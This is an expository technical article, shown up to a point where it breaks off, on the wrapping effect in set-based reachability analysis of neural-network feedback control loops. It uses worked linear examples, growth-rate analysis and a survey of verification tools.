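# The wrapping effect in reachability analysis of neural feedback loops

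## What is the wrapping effect?

The wrapping effect is an error that builds up in computations with sets. A program applies a transformation to a set of points, encloses the result in a simple shape such as a rectangle, and starts the next step from that shape. The shape contains points that are not in the true result. The next step transforms these extra points along with the true ones, and enclosing the result adds more, so the computed set can grow without limit while the true set stays small. Numerical mathematicians have known about the problem since the 1960s. It matters again because engineers want to prove that machines controlled by neural networks are safe, and most of their tools compute with sets in this way.

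### A neural feedback loop

In a *neural feedback loop*, a neural network controls a dynamical system, called the *plant*, by computing the plant's control input from its state. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lists aerial navigation, autonomous vehicles and legged robots among the existing uses of such loops.

A cart on a straight track makes a small plant. Its state is a pair of numbers, the position p in metres from the middle of the track and the velocity v in metres per second. Once a second the network receives p and v and outputs an acceleration u, which the motor applies for the whole of the next second. Elementary mechanics then gives

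$$p(k+1) = p(k) + v(k) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(k), \qquad v(k+1) = v(k) + u(k).$$

One such cycle is a *control step*. With x for the state (p, v), f for the plant and N for the network, the whole loop is a single map applied over and over:

$$x(k+1) = f(x(k), N(x(k))).$$

The cart is a simple case of the linear plant in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021). That plant can also have bounded noise in its motion and sensors.

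### Why a proof needs sets

Suppose that the cart may start with any position and any velocity between -1 and 1, and that a barrier comes down at position 1 just before the second step ends. We want to know whether the cart can ever be beyond the barrier at a later step. A thousand simulated runs check only a thousand starting states. The permitted starting states fill a square in the plane of p and v, so a run that puts the cart beyond the barrier could start between two samples. Simulation can therefore find a fault but cannot prove that none exists.

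Formal definitions of safety accordingly range over every initial state. In the version that Akinwande and colleagues use, a loop is safe if every trajectory reaches a goal set within a fixed number of steps and no trajectory is in an unsafe state at any step along the way. The natural object for checking this is the *reachable set* R(k), which contains all the states that the loop can be in at step k. It begins as the set of initial states, and each later one follows from the one before:

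$$R(k+1) = \{\, f(x, N(x)) : x \in R(k) \,\}.$$

This recursion is exact, but nobody can carry it out for networks of useful size; Everett and colleagues call the exact computation intractable. Tools instead compute an *enclosure*, a set that has a simple description and is guaranteed to contain the reachable set. If the enclosure avoids the unsafe states, so does the real loop.

An enclosure that overlaps the unsafe states does not prove that the loop is unsafe, because the overlap may consist entirely of points that the loop never visits. The analysis is then inconclusive. Looser enclosures leave more safe loops unproven, even though they never make a proof invalid.

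### The propagation loop

The most common simple shape is the *box*, a product of intervals, one for each coordinate. In the plane, a box is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The smallest box around a set is the set's *interval hull*. A box in n dimensions needs only 2n numbers, a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate, and programs can handle it with very little computation.

With boxes, the basic procedure for following a neural feedback loop runs as follows:

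1. Enclose the network's output for all states in the current box.
2. Push the box through the plant under those outputs.
3. Enclose the result in a new box.
4. Go back to the first step with the new box.

Everett and colleagues use a version of this loop. For the first step, they use CROWN, which bounds each network output above and below by linear functions of the network's input. They then compute the largest and smallest possible values of each state coordinate after the plant moves, which define the sides of the next box. Their algorithm also accepts shapes with other faces. The linear bounds preserve some of the control's dependence on the state. Bounding the control by a plain interval would instead allow both extremes at every state, which introduces dependency loss, an error separate from wrapping.

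The same alternation appears in current work on continuous-time plants. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a method that bounds the controller's output with CROWN, follows the differential equation for one interval with the control held constant, and then returns to the controller. The method represents sets in a richer form than boxes.

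The guarantee holds for any number of rounds, because if the current box contains R(k), then the image of the box contains R(k+1), and so does any box around that image. But each round transforms every point in the current box, including points outside R(k), and later rounds have no information about which points those were.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses the term *concrete* reachability analysis for bounding each coordinate at every step and restarting from those bounds. *Symbolic* analysis instead treats several steps as one problem, without restarting in between.

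### A square turned by 45 degrees

Wrapping occurs even with the simplest kind of transformation, the *linear map*. A linear map, such as a rotation, multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. It keeps straight lines straight, and in the plane it generally turns a box into a slanted parallelogram.

If a square with sides of length 1, parallel to the axes, is turned 45 degrees about its centre, its width and height both become the length of its diagonal, about 1.41. Its interval hull is therefore a square with sides of about 1.41 and an area of 2. Half of that area is surplus, in four triangles at the corners of the hull. Rump and Kashiwagi, in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*, give this as the simplest example of the effect and attribute it to boxes having no orientation.

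After another 45-degree turn, the true square would fit its original box exactly. But the program has kept only the box of side 1.41, corner triangles included, so it turns that box and needs one of side 2 to hold the result. After eight turns, the true square is back where it started, while the computed box has sides of length 16 and 256 times the area. The box grows this much even though each of the eight boxes is the smallest possible around the set it has to enclose.

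Such rotations are common in control. As a weight on a spring oscillates, its state circles in the plane of position and velocity. When a controller overshoots a little and corrects itself, the state spirals inwards.

The cart behaves like this under a very small network. Let the network have two neurons with the common ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones by zero:

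$$N(p,v) = \max(0, -z) - \max(0, z), \qquad z = \tfrac{1}{2}p + v.$$

Whatever the sign of z, the output equals -z. The network is thus exactly linear, and a program can replace it by the formula u = -p/2 - v without any loss. Substituting this into the plant gives

$$p(k+1) = \tfrac{3}{4}p(k) + \tfrac{1}{2}v(k), \qquad v(k+1) = -\tfrac{1}{2}p(k).$$

The only remaining error comes from boxing. The table compares the interval hull of the true reachable set with the boxes that the propagation loop produces. All the ranges are symmetric about zero, so each entry gives the largest distance from zero.

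| Step | Position, true set | Position, boxes | Velocity, true set | Velocity, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.19 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 1.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

After the first step, the box matches the true set's range in each coordinate, but one corner contains states that no run can reach. A cart can be at position 1.25 after one step only if it started with p = 1 and v = 1, in which case its velocity is now -0.5 and it is already moving back. The box also contains the unreachable state with position 1.25 and velocity +0.5. From that state the next position is 1.19, which is beyond the barrier, while from the reachable state it is 0.69.

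So the proof fails even though the cart is safe. Computing more steps does not help, because the boxes settle at about 1.2 and 0.6 while the true set converges to the middle of the track. In this example wrapping only cancels the controller's progress, but with other matrices the boxes grow at every step.

### Moore's rotating rectangle

The American mathematician Ramon Moore met the problem while developing interval arithmetic, a method for reliable computing that he began work on in 1958. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with an interval and defines arithmetic operations so that the result contains every value the exact calculation could have. For example, [1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7]. A computer can then report guaranteed error limits along with its answer. One of Moore's main uses for the method was solving differential equations from a given starting value, where a program advances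 the solution in small time steps. Hansen (2001), in *Publications Related to Early Interval Work of R. E. Moore*, credits Moore with recognising and naming the wrapping effect, and lists his 1965 paper on automatic local coordinate transformations as an early effort to reduce it.

Moore described the wrapping effect himself a few years later, in *Practical aspects of interval computation* (1968). Solutions that start in a rectangle fill out some region as time passes, which the program must bound at the next step by another rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Moore wrote that if the region is a rectangle in rigid rotation, its bounding rectangle "can grow to arbitrarily large width".

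Moore's numerical test was a pair of equations whose solution is the sine and cosine, which describes steady motion around a circle. The exact flow rotates a rectangle of initial values without stretching it, yet the plain interval method multiplied the error bounds by 420 between x = 3 and x = 9. Using coordinates that moved with the solution reduced the factor to about 15, and Moore held that it could in principle be brought arbitrarily close to 1. The first program to use moving coordinates had instead made the bounds grow faster than before. Moore attributed this to interval subtractions in which related quantities no longer cancelled. This is dependency loss, which has been hard to separate from the wrapping effect from the start.

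### The same error in other computations

Lohner (2001) argued in *On the Ubiquity of the Wrapping Effect* that wrapping affects discrete dynamical systems, which jump from one state to the next, in the same way as differential equations. For decades the literature had treated it mainly as a difficulty with differential equations, which the explanation in terms of rotating boxes fits well.

The wrapping effect can arise in iterations where each vector is a matrix times the previous vector, plus a constant. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2023) lists the many places where Lohner found this pattern, including difference equations, automatic differentiation (a technique by which programs compute derivatives), and systems of linear equations with a triangular matrix. Triangular systems involve no passage of time, but they still fit the pattern because the solver finds the unknowns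 one after another and uses each to find the next.

Revol's example is a digital filter, which computes each output from the previous two outputs and some recent inputs. The output settles near 14 when computed with ordinary numbers, but when computed with intervals, starting from an uncertainty of 0.1 in one value, the width of the result passes 100 at the tenth step and reaches about 10³³ at the hundredth. Someone who saw only the intervals would wrongly conclude that the filter is unstable.

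A neural feedback loop is a discrete dynamical system, so Lohner's argument applies to it directly. The network inside the loop has a similar structure, since each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant before applying the activation function. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) reports that intervals propagated through conventionally trained networks widen exponentially with the number of layers, and identifies this as the wrapping effect. Wrapping can therefore occur within a single control step both between the layers and when the new state is enclosed in a box again.

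The geometric picture explains where the surplus comes from but is awkward for predicting its size. In *A New Perspective on the Wrapping Effect in Interval Methods*, Nedialkov and Jackson treat the problem as one of numerical stability, so it can be analyzed using eigenvalues.

Most remedies change the shape of the enclosure. Rotated boxes turn with the set. Template polytopes add flat faces in directions fixed beforehand. Ellipsoids, which William Kahan suggested in Moore's time, have a smooth surface instead of corners. Zonotopes and the closely related affine arithmetic represent the set as a sum of line segments. Taylor models describe each state as a polynomial in the initial state, with a small interval for the error. Two other families of remedies keep the same shape. One splits the initial set into pieces and follows each separately, and the other, symbolic analysis, encloses the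 set in a box less often. Rump and Kashiwagi observe that every gain from a better shape requires more computing time, and a box requires about as little as any shape can.

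## How fast does the error grow?

For a linear loop x(k+1) = Ax(k), the matrix A alone determines how fast the boxes outgrow the true reachable set. Tracking the widths of the boxes is enough to find this rate. In the examples below, it ranges from no growth to a factor of ten per step.

### From one step to many

Suppose the current box has width w_j in coordinate j. After one step, coordinate i of the state is the sum of the terms a_ij x_j. The coordinates of a point in a box vary independently, so the width of the sum is the sum of the widths of its terms. Each term has width |a_ij| w_j, since the sign of a_ij doesn't affect the width. The interval hull of the new set therefore has widths |A|w, where |A| is the matrix of absolute values of A's entries.

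For a single step this is exact. A tool that boxes the set again at every step applies the same rule k times, whereas the true set after k steps is the image of the initial box under the single matrix A^k. The two sets of widths are

$$w_{\text{true}}(k) = |A^k|\,w(0), \qquad w_{\text{boxes}}(k) = |A|^k\,w(0).$$

Both hulls have the same centre, so they differ only in width. The first formula multiplies the matrices and then takes absolute values, while the second takes absolute values before multiplying.

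For the cart with its two-neuron network, the order matters in just one entry at the second step:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3/4 & 1/2 \\ -1/2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad |A^2| = \begin{pmatrix} 5/16 & 3/8 \\ 3/8 & 1/4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad |A|^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 13/16 & 3/8 \\ 3/8 & 1/4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top-left entry describes how the starting position affects the position two steps later. Part of the position carries over, which contributes 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16. The position also changes the velocity, through the controller's push towards the middle, and the velocity then changes the position, which contributes -1/2 × 1/2 = -1/4. In the true loop these two effects partly cancel, leaving 5/16. The box computation adds their absolute values to get 13/16, and this is the entire reason the computed position bound is 1.19 instead of 0.69.

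The same calculation works for any matrix and any number of steps. Each entry of A^k sums the contributions of all k-step routes from one coordinate to another, and the corresponding entry of |A|^k sums their absolute values. If the positive contributions add up to P and the negative ones to -N, the true entry has size |P - N|, but the box calculation uses P + N. The surplus is twice the smaller of P and N. Wrapping error in a linear loop therefore comes from lost cancellation, and the bounds on each coordinate stay exact when nothing cancels.

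### Shear, and shear with feedback

A slanted set need not produce compounding error. If the cart's motor is off, the cart coasts, and with a time step of h its state changes by

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & h \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & kh \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This map is a *shear*. It shifts each point's position in proportion to its velocity, so a square leans over further with every step. When h is positive, A has no negative entries, so |A|^k equals |A^k|, and boxing the set at every step still gives the exact range of each coordinate. For example, if h is 1 and both coordinates start between -1 and 1, the position after four steps lies between -5 and 5. A cart that starts at position 1 with velocity 1 does reach 5.

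The box has area 20 and the true parallelogram still has area 4, so most of the states in the box are unreachable. These extra states are irrelevant for a barrier at a fixed position, but they matter for a condition that combines position and velocity. After four steps, for example, p - 4v equals the starting position and so lies between -1 and 1, but the box allows any value from -9 to 9. Area is therefore a poor guide to whether a safety proof will fail.

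The result for the shear holds for every matrix without negative entries. It also holds for any matrix whose negative signs can all be removed by reversing some axes, because reversing an axis turns boxes into boxes.

Feedback usually breaks this condition. Take the shear with h = 1/2 and let the velocity respond to the position with the opposite sign, along with some damping:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1/2 \\ -1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

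This loop shrinks every state to 0.18 of its starting value in twelve steps. If we box the set at each step, the widths instead grow by factors of 29.6 for the position and 18.3 for the velocity. These widths would be correct for a loop with matrix |A|, where the -1/2 becomes +1/2 and the controller pushes the state away from the origin. Boxes around a stabilised system can therefore grow as though its feedback were destabilising, which is a problem for a method meant to verify controllers.

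### The growth rate

In the long run, powers of a matrix grow or shrink at a rate set by its *spectral radius* ρ, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. The true set grows or shrinks at the rate ρ(A), and the boxes at the rate ρ(|A|), which is never smaller. In the last example, ρ(A) is 0.87 and ρ(|A|) is 1.31, so the true set shrinks by 13% per step on average while the boxes grow by 31%.

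Neumaier (2002), in *Taylor forms*, gives a short proof that the boxes grow at least this fast. Because |A| has no negative entries, it has an eigenvector u with no negative entries whose eigenvalue is the spectral radius q. If the widths are at least δu at some step, however small δ > 0 is, then one step later they are at least |A|δu = qδu, and after k steps they are at least q^k δu. This applies even to a loop that starts from a single known state, because rounding errors introduce the first δ. With q = 1.41, the value for a 45-degree turn, an error of 10⁻¹⁶ exceeds 0.01 after about 93 steps.

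Revol collects the known results for loops that also receive a constant or uncertain input at each step. If ρ(|A|) is below 1, the boxes converge to the same fixed box from every initial box. If it is above 1, they diverge. If it is exactly 1, a fixed box exists only under further conditions on A.

The cart is on this boundary. Its spectral radius is 0.5, so the true set halves with each step on average. But ρ(|A|) is exactly 1, which is why its boxes settled at 1.2 and 0.6 instead of shrinking to nothing or growing without limit. Now suppose a small, unpredictable disturbance changes the velocity by up to 0.1 metres per second at every step. In the true loop, the controller keeps correcting for these disturbances, so together they never shift the position by more than 0.12 metres. The boxes' position bound, however, grows by about 0.04 metres per step without end.

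Revol's digital filter lies well beyond the boundary. Its output follows

$$x_n = 1.8\,x_{n-1} - 0.9\,x_{n-2} + 0.047\,(u_{n-2} + u_{n-1} + u_n),$$

where each input u lies between 9.95 and 10.05. The state consists of the last two outputs, and the spectral radius of its matrix is 0.9487, so the filter is stable. In the recursion for the interval widths, the minus sign before 0.9 becomes a plus:

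$$w_n = 1.8\,w_{n-1} + 0.9\,w_{n-2} + 0.0141.$$

The corresponding spectral radius is 2.208, so the interval width grows from 0.1 to about 10³³ in a hundred steps. The width at the tenth step is already 2.208 times the width at the ninth. We can tell from the two eigenvalue calculations that the interval computation will fail, without running it.

Complex eigenvalues, which the cart and the filter both have, are not necessary for the effect. Neumaier constructs a matrix with eigenvalues 2 and 0.5, so the system stretches along one direction, contracts along another and does not oscillate:

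$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 6.2 & -3.8 \\ 6.3 & -3.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two directions are close together and oblique to the axes, so the entries of A are large and nearly cancel. ρ(|A|) is 10. In Neumaier's test, the only initial uncertainty is an interval of width 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ in the first coordinate. After fifteen steps, the true widths are below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, but enclosing the set in a new box at every step gives widths above 1. Some of this growth is real because the system is unstable, but wrapping causes almost all of it.

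### Why smaller time steps make it worse

When a numerical solution of a differential equation is too inaccurate, the usual response is to take smaller time steps. For wrapping this is the wrong response, as Moore's rotating system shows:

$$x' = y, \qquad y' = -x.$$

Over a time t, this system turns the plane by the angle t:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} \cos t & \sin t \\ -\sin t & \cos t \end{pmatrix}.$$

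For angles up to 90 degrees, both rows of |A| add up to cos t + sin t. Turning a square and boxing it again therefore multiplies its sides by cos t + sin t. Over a full turn divided into n equal steps, the sides of the box grow by a factor of

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi}{n} + \sin\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)^{n}.$$

| Steps per turn | Angle per step | Factor per step | Factor per full turn |
|---|---|---|---|
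| 4 | 90° | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.414 | 16 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 1.307 | 72 |
| 32 | 11.25° | 1.176 | 178 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 1.061 | 366 |
| 1,000 | 0.36° | 1.006 | 515 |
| limit | 0° | 1 | 535 |

Quarter turns add no error, because they map a box exactly onto a box. With smaller steps, each boxing adds less error, but the number of boxings rises faster than the error from each one falls. A step through a small angle t widens the box by a factor of about 1 + t, so over a full turn of n equal steps the total factor approaches e^{2π}, about 535, as n grows. *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005) illustrates Moore's system with an initial square whose sides are 0.1. One turn in very small steps would enlarge its box to a width of about 53.

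The factor of 420 in Moore's numerical test fits this calculation. The test covered six units of time, over which very small steps give a factor of e⁶, or about 403. The errors that the method adds at each step probably explain the difference.

The same is true of any linear system, not only the rotation. If A is the matrix for one short step, boxing after each of two short steps turns widths w into |A|²w. A single step of twice the length gives |A²|w, which is never larger. Positive and negative terms can cancel within a step, before absolute values are taken, but boxing prevents them from cancelling between steps, so boxing more often leaves fewer chances for cancellation.

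For a linear differential equation x' = Bx and a very short step h, the matrix |A| is close to I + hM, where I is the identity matrix and M is B with its off-diagonal entries replaced by their absolute values. In the limit of short steps, the box widths grow like e^{μt}, where μ is the largest eigenvalue of M. For the rotation, μ is 1. Neumaier's matrix with eigenvalues 2 and 0.5 comes from following a differential equation for 0.46 units of time. The boxes grow tenfold if we cover that time in a single step, but the factor approaches 620 as we divide the time into ever smaller steps.

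The signs on the diagonal survive in M, so damping does count in favour of the boxes. The question is whether there is enough of it. Rauh, Westphal and colleagues (2013), in *Exponential Enclosure Techniques for the Computation of Guaranteed State Enclosures in ValEncIA-IVP*, look at linear systems in coordinates that separate their independent motions as far as possible. Each pair of complex eigenvalues σ ± iω leaves a two-by-two block,

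$$\begin{pmatrix} \sigma & \omega \\ -\omega & \sigma \end{pmatrix},$$

which rotates the set at the rate ω and scales it at the rate σ. Removing the minus sign gives μ = σ + ω for positive ω. With very small steps, boxes in these coordinates shrink only if the decay rate -σ is larger than the rate of rotation. If σ = -1/2 and ω = 1, one turn shrinks the true set to a twenty-third of its size and makes the boxes 23 times larger. Many well-behaved controllers let the state overshoot and settle in just this way.

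Long steps have a limit of their own. A program that solves a differential equation cuts off an infinite series at every step and must enclose what it leaves out. Nedialkov and Jackson (2001), in *Some Recent Advances in Validated Methods for IVP's for ODE's*, examine this with the equation y' = λy for negative λ, which has one variable and therefore no wrapping. If the method keeps the series up to the power k - 1, the interval widths diverge whenever

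$$\left|\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{(\lambda h)^i}{i!}\right| + \frac{|\lambda h|^k}{k!} > 1.$$

With k = 2, this happens once h|λ| exceeds about 1.24, although the ordinary method without intervals remains stable up to 2. Shorter steps reduce this error but increase wrapping, so the choice of step size has to balance the two.

In a neural feedback loop, the controller's clock fixes the length of a control step, but the analyst can choose how often to box the set. Revol tests less frequent boxing on linear iterations. If ρ(A) is below 1, A^k shrinks towards zero, so ρ(|A^k|) is also below 1 for some k. Multiplying the matrices for k steps together and boxing only at the end gives intervals that converge. For the cart, k = 2 is enough, with ρ(|A²|) about 0.66. The filter needs k = 10, close to half an oscillation, when the rotated box is again almost parallel to the axes. Revol attributes the divergence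 to a sampling time too short for the state to change significantly between samples.

Revol also calls the method ad hoc and says it does not generalise. It relies on one known matrix that applies at every step. A neural network responds more steeply in some regions than in others, so a tool often knows each entry of the loop's matrix only as an interval. In Revol's preliminary experiments, even when the interval widths were only a thousandth of the matrix's magnitude, fewer than five iterations produced widths several million times those for the exactly known matrix.

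### What splitting the initial set achieves

Instead of changing the steps, one can start from smaller sets. Cut the initial box into m equal parts along each axis, follow every cell separately, and combine the results at the end. Each cell has widths w/m, so after k steps its box has widths |A|^k w/m. The centres of the cells move exactly, and their images spread over widths of (1 - 1/m)|A^k|w. Adding the two gives the overall range:

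$$|A^k|\,w + \frac{1}{m}\left(|A|^k - |A^k|\right)w.$$

The first term is the true range and the second is the surplus. At every step, the surplus is m times smaller than it would be without splitting, but it still grows at the rate ρ(|A|).

For the cart, this is enough for the proof, because its surplus does not keep growing. Halving the position and velocity ranges gives four cells and lowers the position bound at the second step from 1.19 to 0.94. The bound is lower still at later steps. The barrier is at 1, so four short computations prove the cart safe from the second step on.

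When ρ(|A|) exceeds 1, splitting only delays the failure. Splitting each axis into m parts divides the surplus by m, but growth by a factor q per step cancels this after ln m / ln q steps. At 45 degrees per step, each doubling of m delays the failure by two steps. For the filter, ten parts per axis delay it by fewer than three. A state with n coordinates needs m^n cells, so ten parts per axis mean 100 cells in the plane and a million in six dimensions. Keeping the surplus constant over a longer horizon requires m to grow exponentially with the number of steps.

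Splitting reduces errors from curvature more effectively than it reduces wrapping. Neumaier notes that a *centred form*, which bounds a nonlinear function using its value at one point and a range of slopes, has an excess that shrinks with the square of the box's width. Halving the cell width therefore cuts this excess to about a quarter. The wrapping excess of a linear map only halves, so each small box is too large by the same factor as the original box.

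Splitting the initial set also does not reduce the surplus from noise that enters later, because every cell receives that noise at full strength. In Revol's filter, about a tenth of the final width comes from the uncertain input, so even infinitely fine cells for the starting value would leave an interval about 10³² wide at the hundredth step. Splitting the input as well would multiply the number of cells again at every step.

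## How does wrapping differ from the other errors in a neural feedback loop?

In the linear examples so far, wrapping was the main source of error because the boxes were the smallest possible and the program replaced the cart's network with an exact formula. Practical tools rarely have either advantage. When one of their enclosures widens, wrapping is one of four possible causes, and a remedy for one cause may not help with another.

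### Four causes of growth

The reachable set itself may be growing, as it does for the coasting cart in the previous section. Any valid enclosure then has to widen too.

The other three causes are errors. One is dependency loss, which comes from treating related quantities as if they varied independently. Neher and colleagues give a simple example. If x lies in [1, 2], then x/(1 + x) lies in [1/2, 2/3], but interval arithmetic returns [1/3, 1] because it combines a small x in the numerator with a large x in the denominator. The equivalent formula 1 - 1/(1 + x) uses x only once and gives the exact range. In a neural feedback loop, the most important relation is between the state and the control that the network computes from it.

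Relaxation error comes from replacing a nonlinear function with simpler bounds. If the input z of a ReLU ranges from -1 to 1, a tool may enclose the ReLU between the constant 0 and the line (z + 1)/2. At z = 0 the ReLU outputs 0, but the bounds allow any value from 0 to 1/2. Nonlinear terms in the plant, such as the sine of a heading angle, need similar bounds.

Wrapping, in the narrow sense used here, is only the error from enclosing the set in a simple shape at every step. Neher and colleagues distinguish it from dependency loss. They note that when a box encloses a rotated square, the excess comes from the mismatch in shape and is "not a result of dependency".

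For a tool that works with boxes, we can separate these causes by comparing three sequences of boxes. The first consists of the interval hulls of the true reachable sets, and any widening there is true growth. In the second, each box is the smallest one that contains the exact image of the previous box, and any extra width compared with the first sequence is due to wrapping. The third consists of the boxes the tool computes, and any extra width compared with the second comes from dependency loss, relaxation error or both.

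### A double integrator in which the causes come apart

The cart from the first section is a standard test case that control engineers call the *double integrator*, because the plant sums the acceleration once to get the velocity and again to get the position. Give it a slightly gentler controller with a single ReLU neuron:

$$u = \max(0,\, b + s) - b, \qquad s = -0.4p - 0.8v.$$

If the constant b is large enough, the neuron never switches off in the region of interest, and u equals s exactly. Relaxation error is then zero. Substituting u into the plant gives the loop matrix

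$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.6 \\ -0.4 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The spectral radius of A is 0.632, so the true set shrinks by more than a third per step in the long run. The widths of the tightest boxes are instead multiplied at each step by |A|, the matrix of absolute values of A's entries, and grow by a factor of 1.074 per step.

Now suppose that a tool asks only for the range of the network's output and then lets the plant combine any state in the box with any control in that range. If the box has widths w_p and w_v, the control has width 0.4w_p + 0.8w_v, and the next widths are

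$$w_p' = w_p + w_v + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4w_p + 0.8w_v) = 1.2w_p + 1.4w_v,$$
$$w_v' = w_v + (0.4w_p + 0.8w_v) = 0.4w_p + 1.8w_v.$$

These grow by a factor of 2.306 per step. The table starts from a unit square centred on the origin. Each entry gives the width in position, then in velocity.

| Step | True hull | Tightest boxes | Control treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
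| 1 | 1.40, 0.60 | 1.40, 0.60 | 2.60, 2.20 |
| 2 | 1.00, 0.60 | 1.48, 0.68 | 6.20, 5.00 |
| 3 | 0.44, 0.52 | 1.59, 0.73 | 14.4, 11.5 |
| 5 | 0.14, 0.10 | 1.84, 0.84 | 77.1, 61.0 |
| 10 | 0.017, 0.011 | 2.63, 1.20 | 5,032, 3,976 |

Even in the true hull, the position range widens at the first step before it shrinks, so this widening is real growth. Wrapping first appears at the second step, because the first box is tight around the true set. Dependency loss already occurs at the first step.

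The last column contains no wrapping, even though it also uses boxes. From the corner p = v = 0.5, with the largest control in the range, u = 0.6, the next state is (1.3, 1.1), which is exactly the upper right corner of the next box. The same happens at every later step, because the plant has no negative coefficients and so nothing cancels. A tool that kept the exact shape of the set but still treated the control as independent would therefore get the same widths, including 14.4 and 11.5 at the third step. In this example, a more accurate shape would reduce the widths only if the tool also accounted for how the control depends on the state.

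The same problem occurs with more elaborate shapes. *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (2022) describes how to compute the set of network outputs exactly, but warns against computing the plant's term and the control's term separately and then adding every point of one set to every point of the other. The resulting set is larger than the true reachable set, even though both terms are exact. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) gives the same warning for a richer kind of set.

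### Why feedback is hard to enclose

Write P for the plant's own matrix, B for the column through which the control enters, and K for the row of controller gains, so that A = P + BK. The three columns of the table then follow from

$$|(P+BK)^k|, \qquad |P+BK|^k, \qquad (|P|+|B||K|)^k.$$

Using the tightest boxes discards the signs after each step, as the previous section showed. Treating the control as independent of the state discards them within the step, before the control's effect is combined with the state's.

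A stabilising controller works because its output depends on the state. Without the motor, the cart would keep all of its velocity from one second to the next. The controller subtracts 0.8 of that velocity, leaving 0.2. An analysis that treats the control as independent of the state adds the 0.8 instead, and the coefficient becomes 1.8. Larger gains increase the coefficient further, so this kind of analysis gives its worst results for the controllers that correct most forcefully.

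A tool can compute this cancellation correctly and still lose the controller's effect over several steps. The controller creates a relation between position and velocity, because it has already turned around the carts that are farthest out. A box cannot carry that relation from one step to the next, so the cart's box in the first section also contained a state at the far right that was still moving outwards.

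### The dispute over the term

Much of the literature on neural feedback loops uses "wrapping effect" more broadly. The best-known case is an experiment in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* (Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2019). It combined the existing tools Flow\*, which encloses solutions of differential equations, and Sherlock, which computes the range of a network's output. In each control step, Sherlock computed an interval for the control input, and Flow\* enclosed the plant's trajectories for all inputs in that interval.

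One test used Tora, an electromechanical benchmark with four state variables, and a network of 300 neurons. Each coordinate of the initial set was only 0.01 wide. After two control steps, the error had grown too large for the analysis to continue. Dutta and colleagues found that the combination worked on none of their ten main benchmarks, and they blamed the wrapping effect.

If wrapping is defined in the narrow sense, most of this failure looks like dependency loss. Flow\* represents the state by Taylor models, which, unlike plain boxes, can hold relations between coordinates. Sherlock's encoding of a ReLU network as an optimisation problem is exact, so relaxation error in the network should be small. But connecting the two tools discards the dependence of the control on the state, and the double integrator shows that this loss alone can make an enclosure explode. The experiment does not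 measure each error's contribution separately, though, and some wrapping may have contributed.

The remedy points the same way. Dutta and colleagues replaced the output range by a polynomial in the state plus an error interval. For a larger initial set of Tora, 0.1 wide in each coordinate, the polynomial was almost linear:

$$u \approx 0.62 + 1.01x_1 + 0.54x_2 - 0.69x_3 - 2.1x_4,$$

with an error of at most 0.018. Over this set the polynomial varies by about 0.43. A plain output range would pass all of that variation to the plant as if it were unrelated to the state. The polynomial keeps the relation and leaves an unexplained interval only 0.036 wide, about a twelfth as much. With this change, the analysis covered all 20 control steps in 37 seconds.

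*Verisig 2.0*, by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, uses the term "wrapping effect" even more broadly in its introduction, for over-approximation by convenient sets in general. Later, when explaining how the tool carries Taylor models through a network, the paper uses the term more narrowly, for the error from putting a box around a set that is not aligned with the axes.

A box loses the relation between position and velocity, so wrapping can itself be described as a kind of dependency loss, which partly explains the confusion. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) describes it this way. It observes that the method of Everett and colleagues preserves the interaction between plant and controller, but that "dependencies are broken from one sample to the next", a break that would be called wrapping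 in the narrow usage.

The distinction still helps an engineer decide what to fix. If the calculation of a single step loses a relation, the engineer needs to change the calculation. If the relation survives the calculation but the stored shape cannot represent it, the tool needs to use a different shape or box the set less often. Chained tools often have both problems. Trapiello and colleagues list several that join separate network and plant analysers, and find that these tools lose dependencies when they switch between the two.

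### Interaction-aware interval analysis

Restoring the link within a step does not require polynomials. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, do it while still representing the state by a box. They start from linear bounds on the network, such as those that CROWN provides:

$$\underline{C}x + \underline{d} \;\le\; N(x) \;\le\; \overline{C}x + \overline{d}.$$

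For a linear plant, the coefficients of these bounds can be added to the plant's own coefficients. The *interaction-based* method does this before separating positive from negative entries. A coefficient of 1 from the plant and -0.8 from the network thus become 0.2 before the method considers the worst case.

Jafarpour and colleagues compare this with two simpler methods on a small continuous-time plant with a linear controller:

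$$x_1' = -2x_1 + x_2, \qquad x_2' = x_1 - 2x_2 + u, \qquad u = -3x_1 - 3x_2.$$

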